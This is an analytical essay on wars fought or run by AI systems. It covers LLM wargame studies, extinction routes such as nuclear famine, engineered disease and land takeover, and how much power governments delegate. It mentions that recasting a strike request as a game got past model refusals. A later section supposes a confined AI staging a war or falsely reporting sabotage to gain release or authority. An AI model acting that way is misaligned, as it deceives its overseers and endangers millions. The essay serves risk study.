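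In the same study, several models refused to answer when asked whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. This is a problem for all these experiments, because the models may have treated the game as fiction, in which case their choices exaggerate what they would do with real weapons. A change of wording was also enough to get past the refusals. An army that wanted advice about a strike could call its request an exercise, and a model might be unable to tell that it was real.

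### Six players and a dispute over Greenland

Most of these experiments involve one or two decision-makers. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, studied a dispute with six: the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Eight models took turns in these roles in a game about American pressure to acquire Greenland. Each game lasted five rounds, and the players could make offers, appeal to institutions, concede or escalate. Escalation included economic pressure and aggressive public statements as well as military threats, so the escalation rates are not comparable with rates of nuclear use.

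In the English-language games, players escalated 10.7% of the time under a neutral description. The rate rose to 28.6% when the description emphasised possible American coercion, and all eight models escalated more. When the description instead emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the rate was 10.9%.

Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercion. Their results don't quite support this, because the legal description seems to have replaced the description of coercion instead of being added to it. Players who read the legal description escalated about as often as those who read the neutral one. Testing whether legal language calms a coercive crisis would require comparing descriptions of coercion with and without legal language. The researchers ran a mixed version, but their main comparison doesn't use it.

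The data also have a serious flaw, because Adl and Williams could classify only 2,185 of the 3,615 games in the archive as records of real model calls. A program that imitated a model produced 1,160 of the others, and the origin of the remaining 270 was uncertain. None of the games in Danish or Mandarin was clearly real, so the study offers no usable evidence about the effect of language. The main results rely on the games in English, but about 15% of those were also imitations or of uncertain origin.

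The coercive description probably has an effect despite the doubtful games. Suppose these games were spread evenly across the descriptions, and their players always escalated under the coercive description and never under the neutral one. The real escalation rates would then be about 16% and 13%, so a small difference would remain even in this extreme case. If the doubtful games were concentrated under one description, the result would be much less certain.

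The researchers expected a Russia instructed to act as a spoiler to increase escalation, but the rate was 16.1% with the spoiler and 22.2% without it. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have led the other players to cooperate. The evidence is weak, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from two-player games to a world with several armed powers.

### Comparisons with people

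High rates of escalation would matter less if people behaved the same way. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues compared six models with groups of MBA students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. Each group played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a fixed list.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students also escalated, and the severity of their choices was near the middle of the models' range.

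The fall in agreement may come from the way the researchers ran the test. The students announced and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. According to their published prompt, Solopova and colleagues had one model decide for every country in both rounds, apparently in a single answer, so the model had no rival to respond to and no results to discuss. The comparison also seems to use only one group of students for each role, so nobody can tell how often two groups would have agreed with each other.

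The models' explanations sounded calmer than their actions. About a third of the explanations focused mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few described the situation as a struggle for power, even as the actions became more severe. Some severe actions may have been meant to deter an opponent and keep the peace, but a minister who read only the explanations could easily miss that the model was escalating.

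Students are also a poor guide to what leaders would do. Payne contrasts the models' nuclear use with the fact that no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the wargames with officers and officials mentioned earlier suggest that people don't necessarily show the same restraint in games. A better comparison would be with experienced officials who play the same game under the same rules and know that nobody will die.

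### How to resolve the disagreement

For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another wargame with AI players, about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The answer given in the title is "We Don't Know". The existing studies differ in too many ways at once to identify the cause. Payne's games had opponents, scores and dramatic stories, while the benchmark had no opponents or scores and only a little drama.

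An experiment that changed one feature at a time would help show how much the rules contributed to nuclear use. Researchers could run Payne's contest over minerals with and without the deadline, keeping every other sentence the same. They could then change the score so that both sides lost points for every city destroyed, and let the players divide the deposits. If nuclear use almost disappeared, the original result would mostly reflect the rules. If it remained common despite these changes, that would be much stronger evidence that the models themselves were dangerous negotiators.

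Each version would need many more games than Payne's tournament had. With 100 games, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change like GPT-5.2's. The researchers would also need to repeat the games with several wordings, in several languages and with the countries swapped. Otherwise they might mistake a reaction to one phrase for a settled tendency.

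These experiments test general-purpose models in invented roles. Jensen and colleagues note that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the underlying model. An army would therefore have to test the exact system it planned to use, and retest it after each update. Most of the models in these experiments are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

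Matlin argues that wargames can expose failures but can't establish that a system is safe. If a system launches nuclear weapons in a game, its owners have a good reason to keep it away from real ones. If it avoids escalation in 1,000 games, it may be cautious, or it may have recognised that it was in a game. Its owners would need other evidence to tell which, such as records of how it behaved in real incidents where it could do little harm.

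## Whether a war between AI systems could kill everyone

Under the worst published estimates, a nuclear war between superpowers would kill billions of people but leave many others alive. Turchin and Denkenberger's analogy with such a war therefore does not show that a war between AI systems could cause extinction.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and that a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. Six catastrophes in a row, each killing 90% of the people still alive, would leave about 8,200 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people.

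This arithmetic could be wrong in either direction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) notes that humanity would also die out if the last survivors couldn't feed themselves or have children, so a catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone directly. But every catastrophe leaves behind the people who were hardest to reach, so the next one would probably kill a smaller share of them.

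### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer's team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, disease and global warming, and asked whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed, not whether any AI would try.

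The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons but could not rule out disease. The team considered deliberately heating the planet a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

This method lets readers check each step of a scenario, which they can't do with an expert's guess at a probability. But the team may not have examined every route. It also studied an AI whose goal is to kill people, whereas AI systems at war with each other might kill people as a by-product.

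### Nuclear war and famine

A nuclear war could kill people far from any target by starting fires. Smoke from burning cities and oilfields could rise above the rain clouds, stay there for years, and block sunlight around the world. Temperatures would fall and crops would fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The table shows three of the wars in the model behind those estimates.

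| War | Warheads | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Killed by the blasts | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 500 | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, farmland cools by up to about 15°C and crops provide around 90% fewer calories three to four years later. In the model, countries stop trading food and eat all their stores in the first year. It leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, which would make the famine worse, and greenhouses and unusual foods, which would ease it. The model uses a population of 6.7 billion, so about a billion people remain even if the blast deaths and famine deaths don't overlap. That drop is fewer than three of the 21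 halvings.

Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise so high. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split dating from the 1980s. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has influenced their scientists' judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how high the soot would rise.

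The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets to how hungry societies behave, and that least is known about fires and people. The report's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the famine model's largest, because the committee assumed that states would keep about half their weapons in reserve. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

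The answer could change the death toll by billions, but it matters much less for extinction, because about a billion people survive even in the pessimistic model. Damage to the ozone layer doesn't change the risk of extinction much either. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer, though far fewer than the famine would.

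Most survivors would probably live in the Southern Hemisphere. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand a global catastrophe. No country south of the equator has nuclear weapons, and the southern oceans would make the cold less severe. Australia and New Zealand come up most often as refuges, although Australia's alliance with the United States might make it a target. In the famine model, Australia's wheat harvest shrinks only slightly or grows. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce more food than they need, and some of their people could keep living by traditional means.

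Survivors could also adapt. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for hardy crops that could feed New Zealand if it lost all trade, including with Australia. It doesn't count the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which would give farmers some time to replant. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, but lists what would happen to industry, energy and trade as a major uncertainty. Two AI systems at war would be likely to attack these.

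The RAND team concluded that if all the world's warheads, more than 12,000, were used, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. These conclusions apply to today's arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and two AI systems that ran arms factories might build more than that. The effect of the extra smoke might not grow in proportion to the number of warheads, because, according to the National Academies, the dimming may level off once the smoke is thick enough. The extra warheads would be more dangerous if one side used them to hunt down survivors, but it would need a reason to do so.

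### Engineered disease

The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and by one estimate, diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

Engineered disease is more worrying. The RAND team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected. The difficulty would be finding and infecting the communities that cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, or killing them in some other way.

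Islands would again have an advantage. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194 elsewhere. A deadlier disease would give islanders a stronger reason to close their borders, but it would also make a single infected traveller much more dangerous.

Disease would be an odd weapon for an AI system that needed people, because it would be hard to confine to the other side. The northern system might weaken the South by infecting the workers who kept its power stations running, and then lose its own workers a month later. A system that didn't need people would not have this reason to hold back, but a rival that didn't need them either would lose nothing in the epidemic. If neither system needed people, mass killing by disease would be useful mainly as a threat against a rival that cared about them.

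### Ruined industry and a ruined climate

A war between AI systems would very likely damage the industry that people depend on, because the systems themselves run on electricity and communications. Cities would suffer first because they need constant deliveries of food, and Jehn and colleagues expect them to become "death traps" in a catastrophe. Smallholders who buy little fertiliser or pesticide would be much safer, and could probably keep producing about as much food as they do now. Further attacks on the power grid would do little harm to farmers who had never relied on it.

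Heating the planet is the only route to extinction in RAND's study where living somewhere remote offers no protection. The team did not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

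RAND's team argued that nobody could unintentionally heat the planet enough to kill everyone, because it would take a huge industrial effort, hidden from everyone who would want to stop it. War would weaken the secrecy part of this argument. If the people who would have objected were dead or powerless, only the rival AI system could intervene, and it might have no reason to stop the warming. But it is hard to see why a system would use its factories to heat the planet when it could build weapons instead.

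Several catastrophes together would be worse than any one of them, but perhaps not as much worse as if each killed people at random, because many of the same people would survive each one. If famine and disease each left a random 10% of people alive, only 1% would survive both. Australia and New Zealand, however, do well against sunlight loss, infrastructure collapse and disease. Jehn and colleagues warn that their choice of countries is illustrative, and that nowhere is safe from everything. The overlap would also leave an attacker who wanted to kill the survivors with fewer places to search.

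### A war that takes over the land

A long war could cause extinction even if no weapon reached the last survivors. Two AI-run economies might take more and more land, energy and minerals for factories, mines and power stations to keep up with each other. If they started with 1% of the world's land and doubled their share every five years, they would cover all of it in about 33 years. If their share grew by 2% a year instead, it would take about 230 years. This expansion would crowd people out, much as farms and cities have crowded out other species.

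RAND's team did not include this route among its three, and it doesn't require an AI system whose goal is to kill people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe something similar for a single advanced system, which might reshape the Earth's environment and cause human extinction out of indifference. A war adds a reason to keep expanding. The northern system aims only to hold one strait, but the force it needs depends on how much force the South has. If each side tries to stay ahead, their demand for military force can grow without limit even though their goals are limited.

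Fighting would slow this growth, because each side would be destroying the other's factories. People might therefore lose more land during decades of hostility with little shooting than in an all-out war. The scenario also requires machines that can build and repair almost everything, and it would give people years to notice and resist. Whether they could still resist effectively would depend on how much power they had kept.

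### What AI belligerents would change

The RAND team thought an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction. A war between AI systems would make some of them easier to meet and others harder.

| What the AI would need | How a war between AI systems would affect it |
|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | Neither side need have it, though one might prepare to kill everyone as a threat |
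| Control of weapons or key industries | Governments might already have handed this over |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people | Less necessary, because people would expect their own side to build weapons |
| The ability to keep running without people | Still necessary, and harder while a rival attacked power stations |

The main reason to doubt that the war would end in extinction is that killing everyone would probably take deliberate effort, and the systems might have no reason to make it. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". A system fighting for control of a strait, for example, would gain nothing by searching the Andes for the last few villages. If everyone did die, it would probably be because the systems kept fighting for a very long time, or because one of them had prepared a way to kill everyone for another purpose.

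Human leaders have a strong reason to avoid a war that ruins the planet. According to Ross, some of the scientists who study nuclear winter call a nuclear first strike "self-assured destruction" because the attacker's own harvests would fail even if nobody fired back. An AI system doesn't eat or breathe, but it does need electricity. Darker skies would reduce its solar power, and Jehn and colleagues expect wind power to fall too, though a system with other sources could keep running. Unless its goals included human welfare, it would have a reason to avoid the famine only if it needed the people who were starving.

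Wars between states also tend to end while both sides still have people, because a government gives up, makes a deal or runs out of soldiers. If the northern government died in the first week, its AI system might keep following the order to secure the strait permanently, with nobody left to cancel it. The survivors of a human war that killed 90% of people could start to rebuild, but if the war never stopped, each port or power station they repaired might become a new target because the enemy could use it.

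### Humans as hostages

Turchin and Denkenberger feared that an AI system might threaten to kill everyone unless a rival that values people gives in. Making that threat would give even a system with no interest in human extinction a reason to build the means to cause it. Unlike a human blackmailer, a system that could do without people would lose little by carrying out the threat.

An AI system that held people hostage to bargain with a rival would gain little by killing everyone, because dead hostages are no use in bargaining. It would do better to threaten one city at a time and keep the rest in reserve. Everyone would be in danger mainly if the threat were automatic, because it could then be triggered by mistake. If an automatic threat had a 1% chance of being triggered by accident each year, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%.

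If the system that cared about people gave in to the threat, it would invite more threats and might hand the world to a rival that had no reason to keep people alive. If it had a reputation for never giving in, threatening people would be pointless, but their safety would depend on the rival believing that reputation. A surrogate goal, such as the uninhabited rock in the earlier example, could draw the threat away from people, provided both systems had adopted the arrangement before the crisis.

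A system that valued people would still try to feed and shelter them, and would probably accept a worse deal to end the war.

### Whether AI can do without people

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. RAND concludes that in its disease scenario, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on" would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. War would cause that shutdown sooner, because power stations, chip factories and data centres would be among the first targets. Production can also fall by more than the share of capacity destroyed, as Jehn and colleagues note it did in Japan during the Second World War, when it dropped by around 80%. So if two AI systems that depended on people fought without restraint, some farmers would probably still be alive when the last data centres stopped working.

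Even without repairs, the machines would not all stop at once. If 5% of a system's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years. Electricity would probably fail well before that, unless robots could maintain the power stations. The most dangerous period for survivors might therefore be the first few years, while automated weapons still had power and people had not yet learned to live without it.

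Dependence gives an AI system a reason to protect people, but only the people it needs. If the northern system needed 100,000 technicians, it would have no practical reason to feed anyone else. The southern system would have a reason to kill those technicians, because the northern war effort would stop without them. Dependence could therefore make civilians a target, and millions might die because the opposing system relied on their work. Dependence is still good protection against extinction, because a system that killed the last of its own workers would soon stop running.

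This protection will last until machines can run the whole chain, from mining ore to making chips and repairing the robots that do the work. Even if robots did 99% of the jobs, production would stop without people if they were still needed to repair the machines that make chips. RAND's team wrote that an AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. AI could become independent of people without anyone planning it, because companies automate mines and factories to save money, and armies at war would want power stations that could repair themselves. AI systems could also stop needing people partway through a long war.

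Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection to the RAND study. It argues that once people had lost control, they would probably never get it back, so an AI could take as long as it needed to kill the survivors. The AI could also order some people to kill others, and past genocides show that this doesn't take advanced technology.

This is a good reply to the argument that remote communities are too hard to find, because an attacker with 1,000 years could keep looking. But the AI would still need a reason to kill the survivors and the ability to run without them. It would also need control, which neither side has while a war between equals continues. The reply therefore applies best to the period after one side has won. Survivors might then pose too little threat to be worth killing, or they might lose their land to the winner's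 expansion. Their fate would depend largely on what the winning system valued.

### Estimates of the probability

Published estimates of extinction risk are higher than this discussion might suggest, but they cover much more than war between AI systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins collect several.

| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Study of the human lineage's survival so far | Extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 a year |
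| Survey of risk experts, 2008 | Extinction from any cause before 2100 | 19% |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | Existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century | About 1 in 6 |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | The part of that due to unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI | At least 10%, according to 38% to 51% of them |

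Only the first estimate is based on a long record, and it does not measure the risk from newly invented technology. The others are informed opinions. Ord, a philosopher, offers his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. They cover existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse with survivors as well as extinction. The last row gives a range because the survey worded the question in different ways.

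None of these figures isolates the risk of a war between AI systems, and it isn't clear which of them would include it. If two obedient systems fought a nuclear war for their governments, a respondent might count it under nuclear war. The "unaligned AI" category might leave it out, because both systems would be doing what their principals had asked. Recent public warnings don't single out such a war either. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe. People could use powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. A war between AI systems could involve both, if people deployed the systems as weapons and then lost control of them.

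The estimates for "any cause" set an upper limit for this route. Someone who accepts Ord's total of 1 in 6 must give this route a lower probability, and a much lower one if other dangers account for most of the total. A survey could produce a more useful number by asking how likely it is that nobody would be alive 50 years after a general war between AI systems began. It would need to ask separately about systems that still depended on human industry and systems that didn't.

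## How the power already delegated would set the severity

The harm from a war between two AI systems would depend partly on what people had let the systems control before it began. If the systems could only write reports, people would have to order the war and fight it. If the systems ran the missile forces, power grids and food supply, people might be unable to stop the war or survive it. This argument is stronger for how long a war could last and who could end it than for how many people would die in the first days, because human leaders already command weapons that could kill billions.

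### The parts of delegated power

Turchin and Denkenberger list five jobs that an advanced military AI might do: plan strategy, direct units, run nuclear warning and retaliation, build new weapons and conduct cyber operations. They argue that each could fail catastrophically even if the AI never improved itself. An AI planning strategy might advise its government that it will lose permanently unless it strikes now. An AI designing weapons might create ones that are too powerful, as nuclear scientists did when their work on the atomic bomb led to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

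The list covers what a system might control, but the severity of a war also depends on how easily people could take back control. A government could ask five questions about any system and measure the answers.

| Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Which weapons and infrastructure does it command? | Number of missiles, share of the electricity supply |
| How fast may it act without approval? | Strikes per hour |
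| Can people countermand it? | Hours until the last weapon obeys an order to stop |
| Could people run things without it? | Share of normal food, water and power they could supply after a week |
| Can it supply itself? | Months it could keep running if every worker left |

The answers matter most in combination. Suppose a system has 2,000 missiles and can fire 100 an hour. If its government can stop it within three hours, it can fire at most 300, and giving it another 2,000 missiles would not raise that limit. If nobody can stop it, it can fire all 2,000 in 20 hours. If it also runs factories that make 50 missiles a day, it can fire about 20,000 in the first year.

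Shutting down the central system might not stop the war. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that autonomous weapons could go on fighting after the AI that controlled them had halted. The third measure is therefore the number of hours until the last weapon stops.

### One dispute at five levels

Suppose the North and the South also dispute a mountain region that holds most of the minerals they need for chips and electric motors. One night a gas leak causes an explosion that destroys a northern ore plant there, but the northern AI system estimates a 70% chance of sabotage. The table shows how the dispute might go if both sides had delegated the same powers. The five levels are invented, and each includes the powers of the level above it in the table.

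| What AI does | Who can end the war | Worst plausible outcome | Route to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The two governments | Leaders order a nuclear war on bad advice | Only those that human leaders could already open |
| Directs units within set limits | The two governments, by recalling the units | A local battle that leaders widen into nuclear war | The same |
| Retaliates automatically | Nobody during the exchange, surviving leaders afterwards | Nuclear war before either cabinet meets | An automatic threat to kill everyone, triggered by mistake |
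| Runs most of the government and economy | Leaders, if they can bear the cost of a shutdown | Nuclear war, then the collapse of everything the systems ran | Collapse on top of famine, though some farmers would probably survive |
| Controls forces and the industry that rebuilds them | Only the systems themselves | A war that outlasts humanity | Decades of fighting that take people's land or kill the last survivors |

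If the AI only advises, the northern president can ask what the 70% is based on, phone the South, or wait for inspectors to examine the plant.

At the next level, each system is allowed to fire on anything within 50 kilometres of the plant. The northern system attacks the southern garrison, and several thousand people die. The limit contains the war only if both sides accept it. If the airfield that supplies the garrison is 45 kilometres away, the northern system is allowed to bomb it, but the southern government might see this as an attack on its homeland and order a wider war. Such limits could also make leaders more willing to start fighting. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, reports warnings that AI could make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

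Automatic retaliation leaves a government no time to reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized officers to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. But an officer can refuse, and Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI could allow that kind of disobedience. Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that two sides could build doomsday devices with mutually exclusive conditions. Suppose North and South dispute a region. The North's device goes off if the South holds the region on 1 January, and the South's device goes off if it doesn't. One of the devices will go off unless someone can disarm it.

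Once AI runs most of the government and economy, ministers may keep the legal right to stop the war but decide that using it would do too much harm. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that power generation, transport and food production could once continue without computers but increasingly depend on them. Suppose shutting down the northern system would kill 2 million people because nobody else could run the grid and food deliveries, while each week of war kills 300,000. A cabinet that expects peace within two weeks will prefer to wait. After seven weeks, the war will have killed more people than the shutdown would have, but a cabinet that still expects peace within two weeks will wait again.

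Elected politicians may also have lost much of their say by then. In the Lem novel that Turchin and Denkenberger quote, a strategic computer asks for loans to increase steel production. If parliament stops to debate the request, the other side's computer can take the lead, so parliament eventually loses the power to decide.

At the last level, the systems mine the ore, build the weapons and repair the power stations. The research group AI Impacts considers killing everyone today to be suicide for an AI, but at this level it no longer would be. The mineral region would also become harder to bargain over, because whoever held it would gain military power, as with the islands that Stalin demanded from Finland.

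Countries need not delegate power in this order. A country could keep an entirely human civil service and still build a robot army with its own mines and factories. Its people could feed themselves during a war but might have no way to stop the fighting. Another country might let AI run its hospitals and ports while people commanded its army. It could stop fighting, but its people might be unable to feed themselves during the war.

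### Why a government might stop protecting its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need their citizens' taxes, work and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order or join a coup. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work and staffed the security forces, every state could be in that position.

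The paper is mainly about peacetime, but its argument also applies to how wars end. In 1918, German sailors refused to sail for a last battle with the British, and their mutiny grew into a revolution that overthrew the emperor two days before the armistice. Robot ships would have had no crews to mutiny. A state that no longer needed its people's work or taxes would also lose less if a city were destroyed, so it might defend its chip factories first.

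Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Relative disempowerment might be comfortable for decades as long as there was enough for everyone. War could turn it into absolute disempowerment within weeks, because a state short of electricity would have to choose whether to power homes or weapons.

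People could see some of this coming by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. Workers' share of American national income has stayed at about 60% for over a century, so a steep fall would be a warning that the state was becoming less dependent on them.

But a state can have other reasons to look after its people. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. An intent-aligned AI system would also protect citizens if its principal wanted it to. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system could do its task as asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. This is plausible for slow changes that nobody ordered, but less convincing for a simple order such as keeping the hospitals supplied, if someone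 who cares about the hospitals can still give it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A war might well interrupt that progress by destroying chip factories and power stations. If that happened while people still knew how to farm and run machines, governments would need people again, and people could regain some of their power.

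### What an AI-run state would inherit

A government that had delegated nearly everything would resemble the AI-states with today's borders and values that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine. It matters which values these systems inherit, because a state's laws may protect its citizens' lives, but its maps and war plans record its claims and its enemies. A northern system that inherited all of these would have a reason to protect northerners, but it would also treat the mineral region as northern land and might have no reason to spare southerners.

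In another paper, Turchin and Denkenberger describe an extreme case in which two military AIs each aim to kill everyone outside their own group of "non-enemies". If the two groups have no members in common, the systems together amount to one AI that aims to kill all humans. The reasoning is sound, but governments rarely go to war to kill every foreigner. It is easier to imagine two systems ordered to protect their own citizens and given no instructions about anyone else. They would not set out to kill people in neutral countries, but neither would have a reason to stop its computer viruses or the smoke from its attacks from reaching them.

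Keeping today's borders would also keep the machines close to people. Turchin and Denkenberger expect warring AIs to hide and spread out their hardware, which would make attacks harder to aim precisely, so more bystanders would die. They also fear that an AI might never return to its original purpose after arming itself, much as the Soviet Union spent enormous sums on its military that could have gone to the workers it was supposed to serve. For example, the northern system might win the mineral region and then use the ore to arm itself against its next rival.

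### When advice is enough

Even a system that only gives advice can be dangerous. The worst outcome hardly changes across the first three levels of delegation, because leaders can start a nuclear war without delegating anything. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* treats delegated launch authority as one danger. Another is that AI could leave leaders less able to make informed decisions, so that they launch weapons they would otherwise have held back.

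According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions about nuclear use. It warns that AI used elsewhere in the military could still hurry leaders into mistakes. Automation bias could also leave people deciding in name only. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this "functional decisional displacement" and cites a media account of Project Maven operators who approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."). The paper adds that the operators may simply have become much better at targeting, and that outsiders can't judge whether they have.

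Some evidence suggests that leaders don't behave differently when a rival uses AI. In early 2023 CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial, described in its report *Algorithmic Stability*. Players faced a rival great power and were uncertain how far it had adopted AI. Varying the level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The results are reassuring about how people respond to a rival's AI, but they provide little evidence about a crisis in which machines make the decisions.

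RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It was a single exploratory game, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. During the conflict, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, to signal resolve. A government could therefore enter a war with AI that only directed units within set limits, and remove the limits a week later. The power delegated before the war would still matter, because a government could give AI control of a missile force in an afternoon but would need years to build factories that ran without people.

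### Power that nobody delegated

An AI system might also take power that no one gave it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a confined AI could stage a nuclear war so that its operators would release it in the hope that it would help them. It could also invent a danger and claim to be the only system able to prevent it. For example, the northern system might report the gas leak as sabotage because it expected a war to bring it more authority. This deception would be very hard to detect, since an honest system could make the same mistake.

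*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several accounts of how people might lose control of AI. In one, the danger comes from power-seeking systems, and in another, from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such systems could do far more harm than their official roles suggest.

Even then, they would need machines to seize. RAND researchers who study robotics warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, although they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. A country that only allowed its military AI to give advice might still have robots in every warehouse, power station and port. The number of machines within reach, and whether people could disconnect them, would have been settled before the war. The claim should therefore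 cover everything a system could realistically take over, as well as what it has permission to use.

### Delegation on one side or both

The five levels assume that both sides delegate equally, but one might delegate far more than the other. Suppose the two sides decide independently, and a government run by people has a 60% chance of trying to end a war in its first week, while an automated one has a 10% chance. The table shows the chance that the war ends that week, based on these made-up figures.

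| Who has automated | Either side can end the war alone | Both must agree to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 84% | 36% |
| One side | 64% | 6% |
| Both sides | 19% | 1% |

If the North can end the war alone, for example by giving up the mineral region, there is still a good chance of peace when only the South has automated. Most of the danger then comes from the second side's decision to automate. If both must agree to a ceasefire, nearly all the danger comes from the first side's decision, and the North gains little from keeping people in charge unless the South does too. This supports Fujimoto and Benz's suggestion that preserving human authority, even in an adversary's forces, may serve everyone's security better than letting AI act unchecked.

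One-sided delegation has other effects that the table leaves out. The side that automates might get its way without fighting. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation made the British politicians they surveyed less willing to defy a nuclear threat. Once fighting had begun, the two sides might misunderstand each other more. RAND's wargame report concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals humans use in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. If the northern government pulled its troops back as a gesture, the southern system might treat the withdrawal as an opportunity to advance. Two automated systems could at least use a ceasefire code that both had been built to recognise.

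### When more delegation could reduce the harm

Giving an AI system more power can sometimes make a war less destructive. A system that is allowed to fire but not to offer terms can respond to the explosion at the ore plant only by firing. If it could also propose a ceasefire, or share the output of the mines for a month while inspectors worked, it might do less damage. That authority would be dangerous if it let the system give away things its government wanted to keep, so the government would have to choose carefully which concessions to allow.

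*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out a framework for how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. In the mineral dispute, those things would include food, water and heat. If the North kept grain stores, hand-operated water valves and power stations that could run without the AI, the shutdown might kill 200,000 people instead of 2 million. A cabinet losing 300,000 people a week would then have reason to order the shutdown in the first week, even if it expected peace in the second.

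## Proposals for preventing such a war

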